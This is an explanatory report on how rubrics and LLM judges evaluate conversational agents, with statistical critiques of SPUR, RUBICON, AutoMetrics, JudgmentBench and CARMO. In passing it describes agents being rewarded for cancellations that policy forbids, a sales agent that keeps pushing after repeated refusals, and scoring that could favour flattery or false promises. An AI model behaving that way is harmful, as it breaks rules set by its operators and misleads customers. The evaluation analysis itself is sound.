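### Faults in human rubrics

Rubrics take people a long time to write. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 2,800 hours of work on a benchmark with 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, or about 28 hours per question. Many of the criteria people add cover things users don't explicitly ask for. For example, a good answer to a question about a medical treatment also mentions side effects.

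Sharma and colleagues tested three commercial research agents. Of the criteria the agents missed, 45% to 50% involved either meeting unstated requirements or combining information from several sources. The study didn't test rubrics that a model had written from scratch. But if models often miss unstated requirements when they answer a question, they may well miss the same requirements when they write its rubric, and the rubric then wouldn't check for some of the agents' most common failures.

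Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand and rephrase the human-written criteria. Agreement between LLM judges and people then fell by roughly 15 to 20 points, probably because the new wording changed the criteria's meaning. Short examples in the criteria, such as the name of a relevant study, raised agreement by one to four points.

Rubrics written by people also have faults. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study by Aich and colleagues, identified eight kinds of fault in rubrics. Three experts examined 85 rubrics from five collections, revising their list of faults until they found no new kinds. The table shows how many of the human and generated rubrics had each fault.

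| Fault | Meaning | Human | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses terms such as "engaging" without a standard | 52.6% | 86.7% |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements in one criterion | 26.3% | 60.0% |
| Ungrounded | Asks for a factual check without the facts or a source | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 63.2% | 20.0% |
| Missing criteria | Leaves out an expected requirement | 47.4% | 36.7% |
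| Redundant | Counts the same requirement more than once | 26.3% | 23.3% |
| Low signal | Gives good and bad answers similar scores | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| Hackable | Lets a poor answer get a top score easily | 0.0% | 13.3% |

The human rubrics were clearer and harder to exploit than the generated ones, but they were more often too strict or aimed at the wrong thing. The ban on calculating in the savings example might be one such fault. The human rubrics also left out requirements more often, which seems to contradict RubricBench.

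The human and generated rubrics came from different collections and covered different tasks, so the comparison between them isn't direct. The generated rubrics also came from methods that learn from observed failures or from answers people have compared, so those methods had more information than the request alone. The percentages are consistent with samples as small as 19 human and 30 generated rubrics, and the experts agreed least often about which rubrics were misaligned or rigid. The figures are a reason not to assume that a human rubric is complete and correct, but given these limits they don't show that models are better than people at thinking of requirements.

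GPT-5.2 was better at finding some of these faults than others. It matched the experts fairly well on subjective wording, with an F1 of 0.86, but scored 0.69 for missing criteria and 0 for hackable rubrics. (F1 combines the share of faults found with the share of reported faults that are real, and 1 is perfect.) *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), which applies the same categories to medical benchmarks, treats missing criteria as a fault of the whole rubric, not of any one item.

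### From single requests to conversations

RubricBench has no agents with tools, no company rules and no simulated customers, and its judges choose between two answers instead of scoring one conversation. The gap of 22 to 28 points therefore can't be used as an estimate for purpose-derived rubrics, which could do better or worse.

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) come closer to the purpose-derived case. They gave five models a general description of each task, sometimes with examples, and asked for criteria. The tasks were replying in a casual conversation, following instructions, and summarising news articles or biomedical papers. The models usually wrote five to eight criteria.

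For the casual conversations, 75% to 100% of the distinct criteria that models wrote from the description alone corresponded to a human one. In RubricBench, most generated criteria matched no human criterion. But the human criteria for the casual conversations are broad qualities, and models can come up with "coherence" much more easily than "admits that the converter can't handle every query".

Siro and colleagues also tested whether one model could use another's criteria. When other models scored conversations using Llama's criteria, the rank correlations between their scores and Llama's were 0.67 to 0.90. For biomedical summaries, the correlations were −0.19 to 0.39. Chen and colleagues conclude in their survey that it is a mistake to generate a rubric once and use it with every model. The biomedical results support that, but the conversation results mostly don't.

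The biomedical results also don't show that the generated criteria were at fault. Even when the models scored the biomedical summaries with human criteria, their scores correlated with people's at only −0.09 to 0.30. The models probably lacked the knowledge to judge the summaries, and better criteria wouldn't have supplied it.

The good results for conversations are also of limited use for judging a customer-service agent. Llama's five criteria were coherence, understanding, engagement, fluency and relevance. None of them measures whether a reply is true, follows a rule or matches what the agent did with its tools.

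## RUBICON and AutoMetrics: learning criteria from users' reactions

RUBICON and AutoMetrics write criteria by having a model work out what distinguishes conversations that went well from those that went badly. Both systems also give the model a description of the task, but their main input is a set of labelled examples, so their rubrics are neither purpose-derived nor request-derived. People's reactions, like the labelled answers that OpenJudge uses, may reveal things that a system prompt leaves out.

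### Reading the user's side

RUBICON builds on SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics), a method from *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024). SPUR learns from conversations in which users of Bing Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, clicked thumbs up or thumbs down.

GPT-4 first takes each conversation, along with the button the user clicked, and gives up to three reasons for the user's satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condenses these reasons, 100 at a time, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. For example, satisfied users thank the chatbot or ask curious follow-up questions, while dissatisfied users repeat their request or point out errors. For a new conversation, GPT-4 identifies which signs are present and rates the likely effect of each from 1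 to 10. The score is the sum of the ratings for satisfaction minus the sum for dissatisfaction.

The prompt tells the judge to evaluate the user's messages and use the chatbot's replies only as context. This makes sense for estimating satisfaction, but the resulting score doesn't measure whether the chatbot was right.

With about 400 labelled Copilot conversations, SPUR reached an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4 without a rubric and 0.73 for a simple statistical model. On three collections of task-oriented conversations with labels from other researchers, it beat GPT-4 without a rubric by 0.01 to 0.09. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) reran SPUR on the same three collections with "neutral" as a third label and got much lower scores, but the extra label makes the results hard to compare.

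Lin and colleagues also found that rubrics learned from each collection raised F1 by 9% to 21% over the Copilot rubric. For instance, one sign in the rubric for a booking system but not in Copilot's was that the user had to compromise on what they wanted.

### RUBICON's debugging conversations

A programmer trying to fix a bug may write neither thanks nor complaints. *RUBICON* (Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues, 2024) argues that SPUR works less well in such conversations and tends to produce criteria that are too broad. It aims to measure progress on the task as well as satisfaction.

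RUBICON uses 100 conversations, collected over 30 days, from an assistant that helps programmers debug C# code. Two of the paper's authors, both experienced software engineers, labelled each conversation good or bad according to whether the assistant gave concrete help. The labels therefore come from engineers who read the conversations, not from the users. The engineers agreed on 17 of the 20 conversations they both labelled independently. The paper calls this "almost perfect" agreement, but kappa would be only 0.70 if each engineer called half the conversations good.

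As in SPUR, GPT-4 gives up to three reasons for each label, but RUBICON's prompts add knowledge about the domain and about conversation in general. The domain knowledge is that the assistant should understand the bug, ask for more information, investigate and then offer solutions. For conversation, RUBICON uses the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims that speakers should say enough but not too much, be truthful, stay relevant and be clear. GPT-4 also assesses whether the user or the assistant held up progress. This exposed faults outside the assistant, such as the lack of an obvious way for users to give it a new file.

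The domain instructions make the criteria more specific. Biyani and colleagues contrast the generic criterion "does not help the user" with "does not provide new or specific debugging guidance". A judge can apply the second more easily because it specifies what kind of help to look for.

SPUR keeps rewriting one short list, whereas RUBICON builds a large pool of criteria, removes duplicates and then selects. A judge rates how well each criterion describes each training conversation, on a scale that runs from 0 to 10 for signs of satisfaction and from 0 to −10 for signs of dissatisfaction. The selection algorithm starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the criterion that does most for two qualities:

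- **Separation:** the average total score of the good conversations minus that of the bad ones.
- **Sharpness:** how cleanly a single cut-off score divides the two groups.

It selects criteria that help tell the groups apart, whether or not people consider them important, and stops at ten of each kind.

Biyani and colleagues trained RUBICON on half of the conversations and tested it on the other half. They compared it with SPUR trained on the same data, the published Copilot rubric, and a version of that rubric that an engineer had adapted by hand. The published precision and recall are consistent with a test set of 25 good and 25 bad conversations, and the last two columns are calculated from that split.

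| Rubric | Separation | Accuracy | Good conversations recognised | Bad conversations recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | 3.0 | 58% | 19 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| Copilot rubric | 11.0 | 70% | 22 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Copilot rubric, adapted by hand | 11.3 | 76% | 22 of 25 | 16 of 25 |
| RUBICON | 27.4 | 76% | 24 of 25 | 14 of 25 |

RUBICON separated the groups far better than the others, but it was no more accurate than the hand-adapted rubric, in which the engineer had replaced seven of the 20 Copilot criteria by intuition. The hand-adapted rubric also identified two more of the bad conversations than RUBICON did, and those are the ones a developer most needs to find. With only 50 test conversations, a 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 76% runs from about 63% to 86%.

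RUBICON did label more conversations with confidence. For 84% of the test conversations, its score was far enough from the uncertain middle range to give a label with at least 90% precision, compared with 64% for the hand-adapted rubric and 28% for SPUR. These figures may be too high if Biyani and colleagues set the limits of the middle range on the test conversations.

SPUR did worse than the Copilot rubric, which came from a different product. Lin and colleagues had instead found that a locally learned rubric works better. Fifty training conversations may be too few for SPUR.

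The most informative result comes from removing parts of RUBICON's prompts. Accuracy fell to 64% without the conversational maxims and related instructions, and to 52% without the domain instructions. With both removed, RUBICON classified every conversation as good. Labelled conversations were therefore not enough to produce a useful rubric unless the prompts also explained what the assistant was for.

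Microsoft's July 2024 post *RUBICON* describes applying the criteria to more than 12,000 debugging conversations in Visual Studio, its programming environment. One criterion began "The AI gave a solution too quickly", and Microsoft responded by making the assistant investigate more and ask for more information. The restaurant rubric in Foundry's documentation, by contrast, rewarded an agent for avoiding unnecessary questions. The post doesn't report whether programmers fixed more bugs after Microsoft changed the assistant.

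### AutoMetrics: weights from feedback

RUBICON gives all the selected criteria equal weight, which Biyani and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation because some matter more than others. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, use feedback to set the weights as well. The feedback can be a rating, a thumbs up or down, or behaviour, such as whether a programmer accepted a suggested code change.

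AutoMetrics first gives a model a description of the task and examples of well-rated and badly rated outputs, and prompts it to identify how they differ. The answers become ten short criteria and five longer ones that describe each score from 1 to 5. The system also builds two LLM judges directly from the feedback, one by choosing rated examples to show the judge and the other by automatically improving the judge's prompt.

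AutoMetrics then adds existing measures from a bank of 48, which range from readability formulas to toxicity detectors. Each measure has a page documenting its uses and limits. A search compares these pages with the task description and narrows the combined pool of new and existing measures to 30.

The last step weights the measures by partial least squares, a form of regression that can cope with many overlapping measures and few examples. AutoMetrics puts all the measures on a common scale and finds the weighted combination that varies most closely with the feedback. In the simple version it uses, this amounts to:

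wⱼ = rⱼ / √(Σ rₖ²)

where wⱼ is the weight of measure j, and rⱼ is its correlation with the feedback. The system keeps the five measures with the largest weights, positive or negative, and recalculates. It then drops any generated criterion with a negative weight. Since each weight depends on that measure's own correlation, two criteria that describe nearly the same thing can both receive a high weight.

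In tests on three datasets, AutoMetrics' performance levelled off at around 80 labelled examples. With fewer, it by default uses only the criteria it generated, because some existing measures may match a small set of ratings by chance.

Ryan and colleagues compared the resulting scores with people's feedback using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The table gives the results with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The column for criteria without feedback shows results for DnA-Eval, in which a model writes three criteria and their weights for a user's request. DnA-Eval is the baseline closest to a rubric derived from the request.

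| Task | AutoMetrics | Judge with the human raters' instructions | Criteria without feedback | Best existing measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.316 | 0.294 | 0.042 | 0.246 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.342 | 0.334 | 0.260 | 0.327 |
| Product descriptions | 0.382 | 0.272 | 0.232 | 0.193 |
| Code suggestions | 0.145 | 0.025 | 0.071 | 0.138 |
| Travel planning | 0.365 | 0.276 | 0.353 | 0.074 |

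AutoMetrics had the highest correlation on every task, but its lead for chatbot helpfulness was tiny. A tau of 0.342 means it ordered about two thirds of pairs correctly, assuming no ties. A developer who already has good instructions for human raters may gain little from learning new criteria for a general chatbot.

The travel-planning results, which come from people working with an agent, are less certain. The dataset has only 72 rated examples, 37 of them for training. When GPT-4o-mini replaced Qwen as the judge, AutoMetrics' correlation fell to −0.034, while the judge given the raters' instructions reached 0.199. The 95% intervals were so wide that neither figure is much help in predicting results on another small dataset.

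People in the same collection also rated how well the agents communicated. AutoMetrics' short generated criteria correlated with those ratings at an average tau of 0.79 for analysing tables of data, but only 0.17 for planning a trip. These samples were very small too, but they give no reason to assume that criteria for good communication work equally well for every kind of agent.

Ryan and colleagues also tested AutoMetrics on the airline tasks from τ-bench, where the rubrics Agentic CLEAR derived from users' requests had probably rewarded forbidden cancellations. They ran an agent eight times on each of 25 tasks and used task success as the feedback. AutoMetrics produced three criteria: applying membership benefits correctly, transferring customers to a human when appropriate, and complying with policy. The last mentions restrictions on cancelling basic economy tickets. AutoMetrics could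 learn this rule from the feedback because a correct refusal counted as a success.

They then used the criteria to improve the agent's instructions automatically. On 25 other tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when the benchmark's verdicts guided the improvement. The difference between 72% and 68% is well within the margin of error. Many of the original airline tasks also have faulty answer keys, which could have affected both the feedback and the test.

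### A rule with almost no weight

The weighting can go wrong, as in this invented example. The kettle shop has 80 rated conversations, 40 with a thumbs up and 40 with a thumbs down. A model proposes three criteria, and the judge marks each conversation as pass or fail on each one.

| Criterion | Passes among 40 thumbs up | Passes among 40 thumbs down | Correlation with thumbs | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
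| Applies the 30-day refund rule correctly | 38 | 37 | 0.05 | 6% |
| Offers a refund, exchange or voucher | 32 | 12 | 0.50 | 58% |
| Doesn't make customers repeat themselves | 30 | 18 | 0.31 | 36% |

The refund rule is the clearest instruction in the shop's system prompt, but it gets almost no weight. The agent nearly always follows the rule, so compliance with it can't explain why some customers were pleased and others weren't. With a full pool of candidates, the rule probably wouldn't be among the final five.

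The low weight accurately describes these ratings, but it becomes dangerous when the shop uses the score to choose a new version of the agent. Suppose one version gives refunds to everybody. After allowing for the common scale, breaking the rule lowers the agent's score by only about a fifth as much as offering a refund raises it. The shop would choose the version that ignores its policy, and it could not have foreseen the problem from the ratings used to set the weights, because the old agent hardly ever broke the rule.

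The shop could check its refund rule separately, as with the restaurant's limit on party size. AutoMetrics' reports help somewhat, since they show the weights and include a warning when the correlation with people's judgements isn't statistically significant. Ryan and colleagues also want domain experts to remove criteria that match the feedback by coincidence, but here the expert would need to notice that a criterion is missing.

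### Users who say nothing

Eighty user ratings are easy to collect for a popular chatbot, but one that hasn't launched has no users to give them. Krawczyk, Kasicka and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Satisfaction Modeling in Sales Dialogues*, simulated 5,200 sales conversations and had an LLM judge rate the simulated customers' satisfaction. On 104 of the conversations, the judge's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the average ratings of three human annotators. That is good agreement, but the annotators weren't customers either. *BoRP* (2026) derives rubrics from unrated conversations, so it doesn't need feedback, but it still needs users to have those conversations.

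After launch, users who click a thumbs button may differ from those who don't. Lin and colleagues trained two small classifiers to detect thanks and complaints in users' messages and ran them on live Copilot traffic for a week. Clicks were more positive than messages because users tended to praise with the thumbs button and complain in words. A rubric learned only from clicks would miss many of those complaints.

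Reading the messages still doesn't help when a user gets one bad reply and leaves. SPUR's rubric has a sign called "Sudden End" for conversations that stop before the request has been dealt with, but a judge can't always tell whether the user gave up or got what they needed. *BoRP* points out that session length is also ambiguous, since a long session can reflect either immersion or confusion, and that figures on whether users return arrive too late to guide quick improvements. A business could also look at sales, as *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) does.

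Users who do respond may want different things. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 6,474 replies that 90 Chinese users had themselves rated. Scores from a SPUR-style rubric correlated at only 0.13 with the users' ratings. A judge that also had a summary of the user's earlier ratings and preferences reached 0.36.

Part of that gap comes from the test, since the SPUR-style judge could give only two scores on a five-point scale. It was better at spotting dissatisfied users than the other judges that had no access to the user's history. A simple method that reused a score from the same user's past ratings reached 0.33, so much of the benefit of personal history may come from knowing how generously someone rates. Still, a single rubric can hide real disagreement between users. For example, if one traveller wants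 a short answer and another wants every train time, a rubric that reflects their average preference may suit neither.

### Satisfied but misinformed

One of SPUR's signs of satisfaction is that the user accepts the chatbot's suggestions "without hesitation, resistance, or challenging it". A user who trusts a confident but wrong answer also shows this sign. The rubric includes a sign for errors, but it applies only when the user points one out. Another sign of satisfaction is that the user shares personal details or asks how the chatbot is doing, so the rubric might favour a chatbot that flatters people or acts like a friend.

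The customer with the leaking kettle could easily have thanked the agent for passing on her complaint and given a thumbs up. The system would then have learned to treat false promises as good service. SPUR can learn about such promises if users discover them before rating the conversation. For example, the rubric for the booking system has a sign called "False Confirmation", for users whom the agent misled about a booking. But the kettle customer would discover the false promise days after rating the conversation.

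RUBICON's engineers were better able to recognise bad advice than a user who had just received it. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) goes further by learning from experts' comments on particular passages instead of one verdict on the whole text. An expert could mark the false promise, so the reason for a low rating would be clearer. But this requires much of the expert work that automatic rubrics were supposed to avoid.

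### Would a correct refusal count as a bad conversation?

SPUR would often score an agent lower for following a policy than for breaking it. Suppose an airline customer asks for a cancellation that the policy forbids, and the agent politely refuses. The customer repeats the request, gets angry and leaves. If the judge rates those three signs of dissatisfaction at 6, 7 and 8, the conversation scores −21. If the agent had broken the policy and cancelled, the customer might have thanked it and shown no frustration. Ratings of 8 and 6 for those signs of satisfaction would give a score of +14. The ratings are invented, but the signs all come from the Copilot rubric.

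A prompt in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) tells the judge to consider whether the agent solved the problem, along with the user's tone, gratitude and frustration. This could help the judge notice when a polite programmer's code still doesn't work. But it may not help when the agent correctly refuses the airline customer's request, because the customer still sees the problem as unsolved.

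None of the papers on SPUR, RUBICON and AutoMetrics reports how users rated correct refusals, so we don't know how often users mark an agent down for one. Some customers accept a refusal if the agent explains it well. Biyani and colleagues address the limits of satisfaction by judging progress on the task, but their "concrete aid" label could also count against an agent that was right not to help. Ryan and colleagues say that the criteria can generalise only as far as the feedback allows, and they advise developers to collect feedback that represents the people whose opinions the evaluation should reflect. For a refund, those people include the customer and the shop, who may want opposite things.

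The airline experiment with AutoMetrics suggests a way to use both. The method learned a policy criterion when the feedback was success on the task, although it could learn to reward forbidden cancellations from customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A developer could have staff decide which requests the agent should refuse, then compare customers' reactions only among conversations where it correctly refused. Those ratings would no longer reward the agent for giving in, and they could show whether customers prefer a short explanation, an alternative flight or a transfer to a person.

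## Rubric scores compared with sales and with experts' rankings

A business can check a rubric against later outcomes, such as sales, as well as against customer ratings. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, which Chen and colleagues cite in their survey, compared rubric scores with sales. Its human-designed rubric used the same criteria for every conversation, so the study tests whether sensible criteria predict sales, but not whether a model can write them.

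### Sixty conversations with matchmakers

The conversations come from a Chinese matchmaking platform where parents register on behalf of their adult children. Consultants talk to the parents and sell them memberships for 469 to 1,688 yuan. The researchers took 60 conversations with human consultants, 25 of which led to a payment. Sales are much rarer on the platform itself, where 319 of 59,316 conversations led to one. Claude Opus 4.6 rated each of the 60 conversations from 1 to 5 on seven criteria.

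| Criterion | Weight | Rank correlation with a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Finds out what the customer needs | 20% | 0.368 |
| Judges when to move forward and when to pause | 20% | 0.354 |
| Shows empathy | 20% | 0.178 |
| Gives correct product information | 10% | 0.156 |
| Handles objections | 15% | 0.143 |
| Fits the brand | 5% | 0.138 |
| Remembers the conversation | 10% | 0.018 |

Only the first two correlations are statistically significant after correcting for testing seven criteria. The sample is too small to rank the others. For example, the 95% confidence interval for memory runs from −0.24 to 0.27, by a standard approximation.

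The weighted total had a correlation of 0.272 with sales. That corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66, so a conversation that led to a sale would score higher than one that didn't about two times in three. Chen and colleagues warn that a consistent rubric can still be "entirely disconnected from the outcomes it is meant to serve", and this one was only weakly connected to sales.

Even that connection may not come from the consultants' skill. The judge also read the parents' messages. A parent who already wants to buy will answer questions readily, which makes the consultant look good at finding out what customers need. The researchers suggest scoring only the start of each conversation to see whether it predicts a later sale.

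They also have no comparable results for AI agents. In an earlier pilot with 14 conversations, those that ended without a deal scored higher on average (2.70) than those that ended with one (2.48). But human consultants made all three deals, while the platform's AI agent made none and scored well on memory. In six of its ten conversations, the AI agent kept selling after the user had refused at least three times.

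### How weak criteria dilute a score

Suppose one criterion has a correlation of 0.4 with sales and three others have none. If the four criteria are unrelated to one another and vary equally, the correlation of their average with sales is:

r = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / √k = 0.4 / √4 = 0.2

Here k is the number of criteria, and each r on the right is one criterion's correlation with sales. The three useless criteria add variation to the total that is unrelated to sales, which halves the correlation.

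Six of the matchmaking rubric's seven criteria had at least a small positive correlation with sales. If the seven criteria had been uncorrelated, this formula would give a correlation of 1.355/√7, or 0.51, between the total score and sales, which is higher than any single criterion's. The researchers found a correlation of only 0.230 when they weighted the criteria equally.

The likely reason is that the criteria overlap. A judge who finds a conversation impressive may rate it highly on everything. If the criteria have an average correlation of c with one another, the formula becomes:

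r = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / √(k + k(k − 1)c)

A c of about 0.66 would produce the observed 0.230. In that case, the five weaker criteria mostly repeat what the first two measure, but less accurately. With equal weights, those five make up five sevenths of the total.

The researchers also tried other weights, much as AutoMetrics fits weights to feedback. The best weighted total, with pacing at 40% and memory at zero, reached 0.351. They chose these weights using the pilot, so the 60 conversations were a partly independent test. Even so, this total did no better than pacing alone.

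Accurate product information, like the kettle shop's refund rule, may belong in the rubric even if it doesn't predict sales. The platform checks some such requirements separately. It rejected one version of its AI agent for failing a single safety test, although that version scored higher on quality than the one it approved.

### Whether a sale is a good outcome

The platform wants sales, but a payment doesn't show whether the parents found the suitable partner they wanted for their child. The researchers report that consultants routinely used scarcity to create urgency when discussing the price, and that some elderly parents bought impulsively late at night. In a set of conversations chosen as successful, half showed a loss of trust after the purchase, with 43% mentioning a refund.

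The sales data count those purchases as successes. The pacing criterion penalises a consultant who ignores a refusal, but it doesn't otherwise penalise false or exaggerated urgency. A developer who optimised an agent for this score could therefore end up with one that pressures people more skilfully. A better measure of parents' interests would be whether they still wanted the membership a month later.

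Automated scores can be compared with experts' ratings instead of sales figures. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a benchmark for AI sales agents, reports a correlation of 0.86 between its automated scores and human experts' ratings. This shows that the scores match the experts' idea of good selling, but not that customers would buy or be glad they did.

In customer service, a developer can sometimes check whether the agent did the task correctly. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations from τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations the raters found satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so a rubric that agreed perfectly with these raters would not have helped find failed tasks. The raters were reading conversations with simulated customers, though, and real customers might react differently.

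### Rubrics and comparisons in legal work

Legal writing can't be checked against a database or sales figures, and a good brief can lose because the facts favour the other side. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, therefore created answers that were meant to differ in quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 carry out 30 legal tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement, at three levels called excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts differed only in the level they requested for six qualities, including depth, precision and completeness.

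Fifty-one lawyers judged the results. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with a rubric or compared the same three in pairs. Legal experts had written a separate rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it, so none of the rubrics were automatically generated.

Yang and colleagues pooled the lawyers' judgments on each task into a ranking of the three levels. They then compared it with the intended ranking using Spearman's rank correlation:

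ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings. With three items, the formula reduces to 1 − Σd²/4. The correct order scores 1, an order with two neighbours swapped scores 0.5, and a complete reversal scores −1. Random orders average 0. Across the 30 tasks, the mean was 0.908 for pairwise comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores.

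The detailed results support a weaker conclusion than the one Chen and colleagues draw from this, which is that rubric criteria can be "structurally disconnected" from what experts recognise as quality.

Pooling judgments makes the 13-percentage-point gap between lawyers and rubric scores look much larger. Individual lawyers chose the answer with the higher intended quality in 66.9% of comparisons, and rubric scores put it first in 54.2%, counting ties as half. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of quality levels. If 17 people are each right 66.9% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right only 54.2% of the time, the majority is right about 64% of the time.

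Length also explains much of the lawyers' success. The answer intended to be better was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues then had Claude write longer versions of the weaker answers, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of the new pairs. They had preferred the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, but in only 43.7% of the new ones. If being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the rate for answers of equal length would be about 57%. The rubric figure of 54.2% isn't corrected for length, so the two aren't directly comparable. A longer legal answer may also be better, because it has room for exceptions and unusual cases.

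The rubrics may have measured something that barely differed between the answers. When two answers were compared on a single criterion, they received the same points about three quarters of the time. In a sample of five rubrics, most items tested completeness. If an intermediate answer already covers the required points, such a rubric gives little credit for explaining them more carefully. That is a weakness if the client needs careful reasoning, but not if the rubric is meant to find missing legal issues.

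When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the way it combined the points also contributed to ranking errors. It gave excellent answers more positive points than intermediate ones (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more for faults (3.0 against 1.9), so the excellent answers scored slightly lower overall. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing deductions made little difference to the lawyers' scores.

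*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that the prompts moved all six qualities up or down together. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are better suited to detecting those differences. Yang and colleagues did test answers with mixed qualities, using GPT-5.4 as the judge, and comparisons still did better than rubrics (58% against 45%). They didn't repeat this test with lawyers.

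Lawyers seem to have detected general differences in quality somewhat better by comparing answers than by using these rubrics, though much of the advantage of comparing probably came from the answers' length. Comparison can't replace a rubric for every purpose. If two versions of an airline agent both cancel a ticket against policy, a comparison can identify the more polite version without showing that both broke the rule.

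### A standard that any fixed rubric misses

Better criteria might have improved either of these rubrics, but every fixed rubric has a limit. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) prove in *CARMO* that for any finite set of criteria, some standard of quality has no correlation with any weighted sum of them. They use this theorem to argue for their method, in which a model writes new criteria for each request.

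An invented example shows how this can happen. The kettle shop scores its agent on two criteria: whether it gives a refund, and whether it explains that the 30-day period has passed. Both look reasonable, since the refund serves the customer and the explanation applies the rule. Suppose the four combinations of met and unmet criteria are equally common, and the shop considers a conversation good (+1) if it meets exactly one criterion and bad (−1) otherwise.

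| What the agent does | Refund | Explanation | True quality | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a refund | 1 | 0 | +1 | a |
| Refuses and explains why | 0 | 1 | +1 | b |
| Says the period has passed but gives a refund | 1 | 1 | −1 | a + b |
| Refuses without a reason | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The two good conversations have an average score of (a + b)/2, and so do the two bad ones. No choice of the weights a and b can therefore make the rubric's scores correlate with quality.

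The general argument works the same way. Take N equally common conversations and n criteria. A standard of quality assigns a number to each conversation, R₁ to R_N. To be uncorrelated with the rubric, it is enough for these numbers to satisfy n + 1 equations:

R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N = 0

cᵢ₁R₁ + cᵢ₂R₂ + … + cᵢ_N R_N = 0, for each criterion i

Here cᵢⱼ is the score of conversation j on criterion i. If N is greater than n + 1, there are more unknowns than equations, so equations of this form have a solution in which the numbers aren't all zero. That solution is the standard the rubric misses. It is uncorrelated with each criterion, so it is also uncorrelated with every weighted sum of them.

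The theorem doesn't show that anyone holds such a standard. For a rubric with ten sensible criteria, the missed standard could be an arbitrary pattern of numbers that no customer or business would care about. Chen and colleagues write that as tasks become more diverse, the probability of a fixed rubric staying aligned with true quality approaches zero. The theorem can't support this, because it gives no probability for any standard.

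It also covers only weighted sums. In the kettle example, the rule "exactly one of the two criteria is met" identifies every good conversation. The shop could also replace the two criteria with a single conditional one, such as "gives a refund if the customer is entitled to one, and otherwise explains why not".

Writing new criteria for each request doesn't remove the limit either. Whatever criteria the model writes, each pair of request and reply still gets one final score. The theorem applies to that score as it does to a single criterion, so some standard is uncorrelated with it too. Gupta and colleagues only conjecture, informally, that adaptive criteria avoid the problem, and they assume that the model can find criteria related to the new standard. New criteria help if they add information about what makes a good answer. Agentic CLEAR wrote new criteria for each airline task, but without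 the policy, those criteria could still reward forbidden cancellations.

### One rubric for every conversation

The kettle example fails because a refund is right in some conversations and wrong in others. This problem arises constantly with a purpose-derived rubric, because a developer uses it for everything the agent does. One overall figure can hide the problem, as with the airline tasks, so the developer should check each kind of request separately.

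A fixed rubric can still work well. Bodhwani and colleagues had LLM judges apply one rubric to about 3,700 airline and retail conversations. The rubric prioritized following the policy and resolving the task, and the judges could see the tool calls and the customer's goal. The main judge's scores predicted success in individual conversations with an AUC of 0.73. A second rubric, which covered only how satisfied the customer would feel and was applied without the tool calls or the goal, had an AUC of 0.49. Because both the criteria and the evidence available to the judge differed, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

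The first rubric's scores, averaged over many conversations, ranked 25 agents in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a correlation of 0.94. But the agents ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. When two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, the worse one got the higher score 31% of the time. Developers choosing between two versions of the same agent will often face differences that small.

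## EvalGen: people revise their criteria as they read outputs

A fixed rubric can only work well if somebody has chosen its criteria well. Most tools leave that to a person who reviews the generated draft, but this may not be enough. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers use a tool that drafts criteria, and most of the developers changed their minds about what they wanted once they read the outputs.

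### Drafting criteria while grading

The EvalGen tool starts from the prompt a developer has written for a language model. GPT-4 suggests yes/no criteria based on that prompt. The same prompt applies to every input, so these criteria are close to purpose-derived ones, although the model being tested does not hold a dialogue. The developer can edit, delete or add criteria. GPT-4 then writes several possible tests for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an LLM judge.

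While GPT-4 works, the developer gives sample outputs a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the test for each criterion that best matches those grades. It then reports the selected set's coverage (the share of bad outputs the tests catch) and false failure rate (the share of good outputs they fail).

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, a fully automatic tool. Two of the researchers marked 49 of 100 product descriptions as bad. EvalGen's four tests caught 73% of these, while SPADE's nine caught 49%, and both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On 84 extracts from medical calls, each tool caught a third of the bad outputs. The researchers had chosen EvalGen's criteria themselves and knew the outputs well, so an ordinary reviewer might get worse results with EvalGen.

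### Criteria drift

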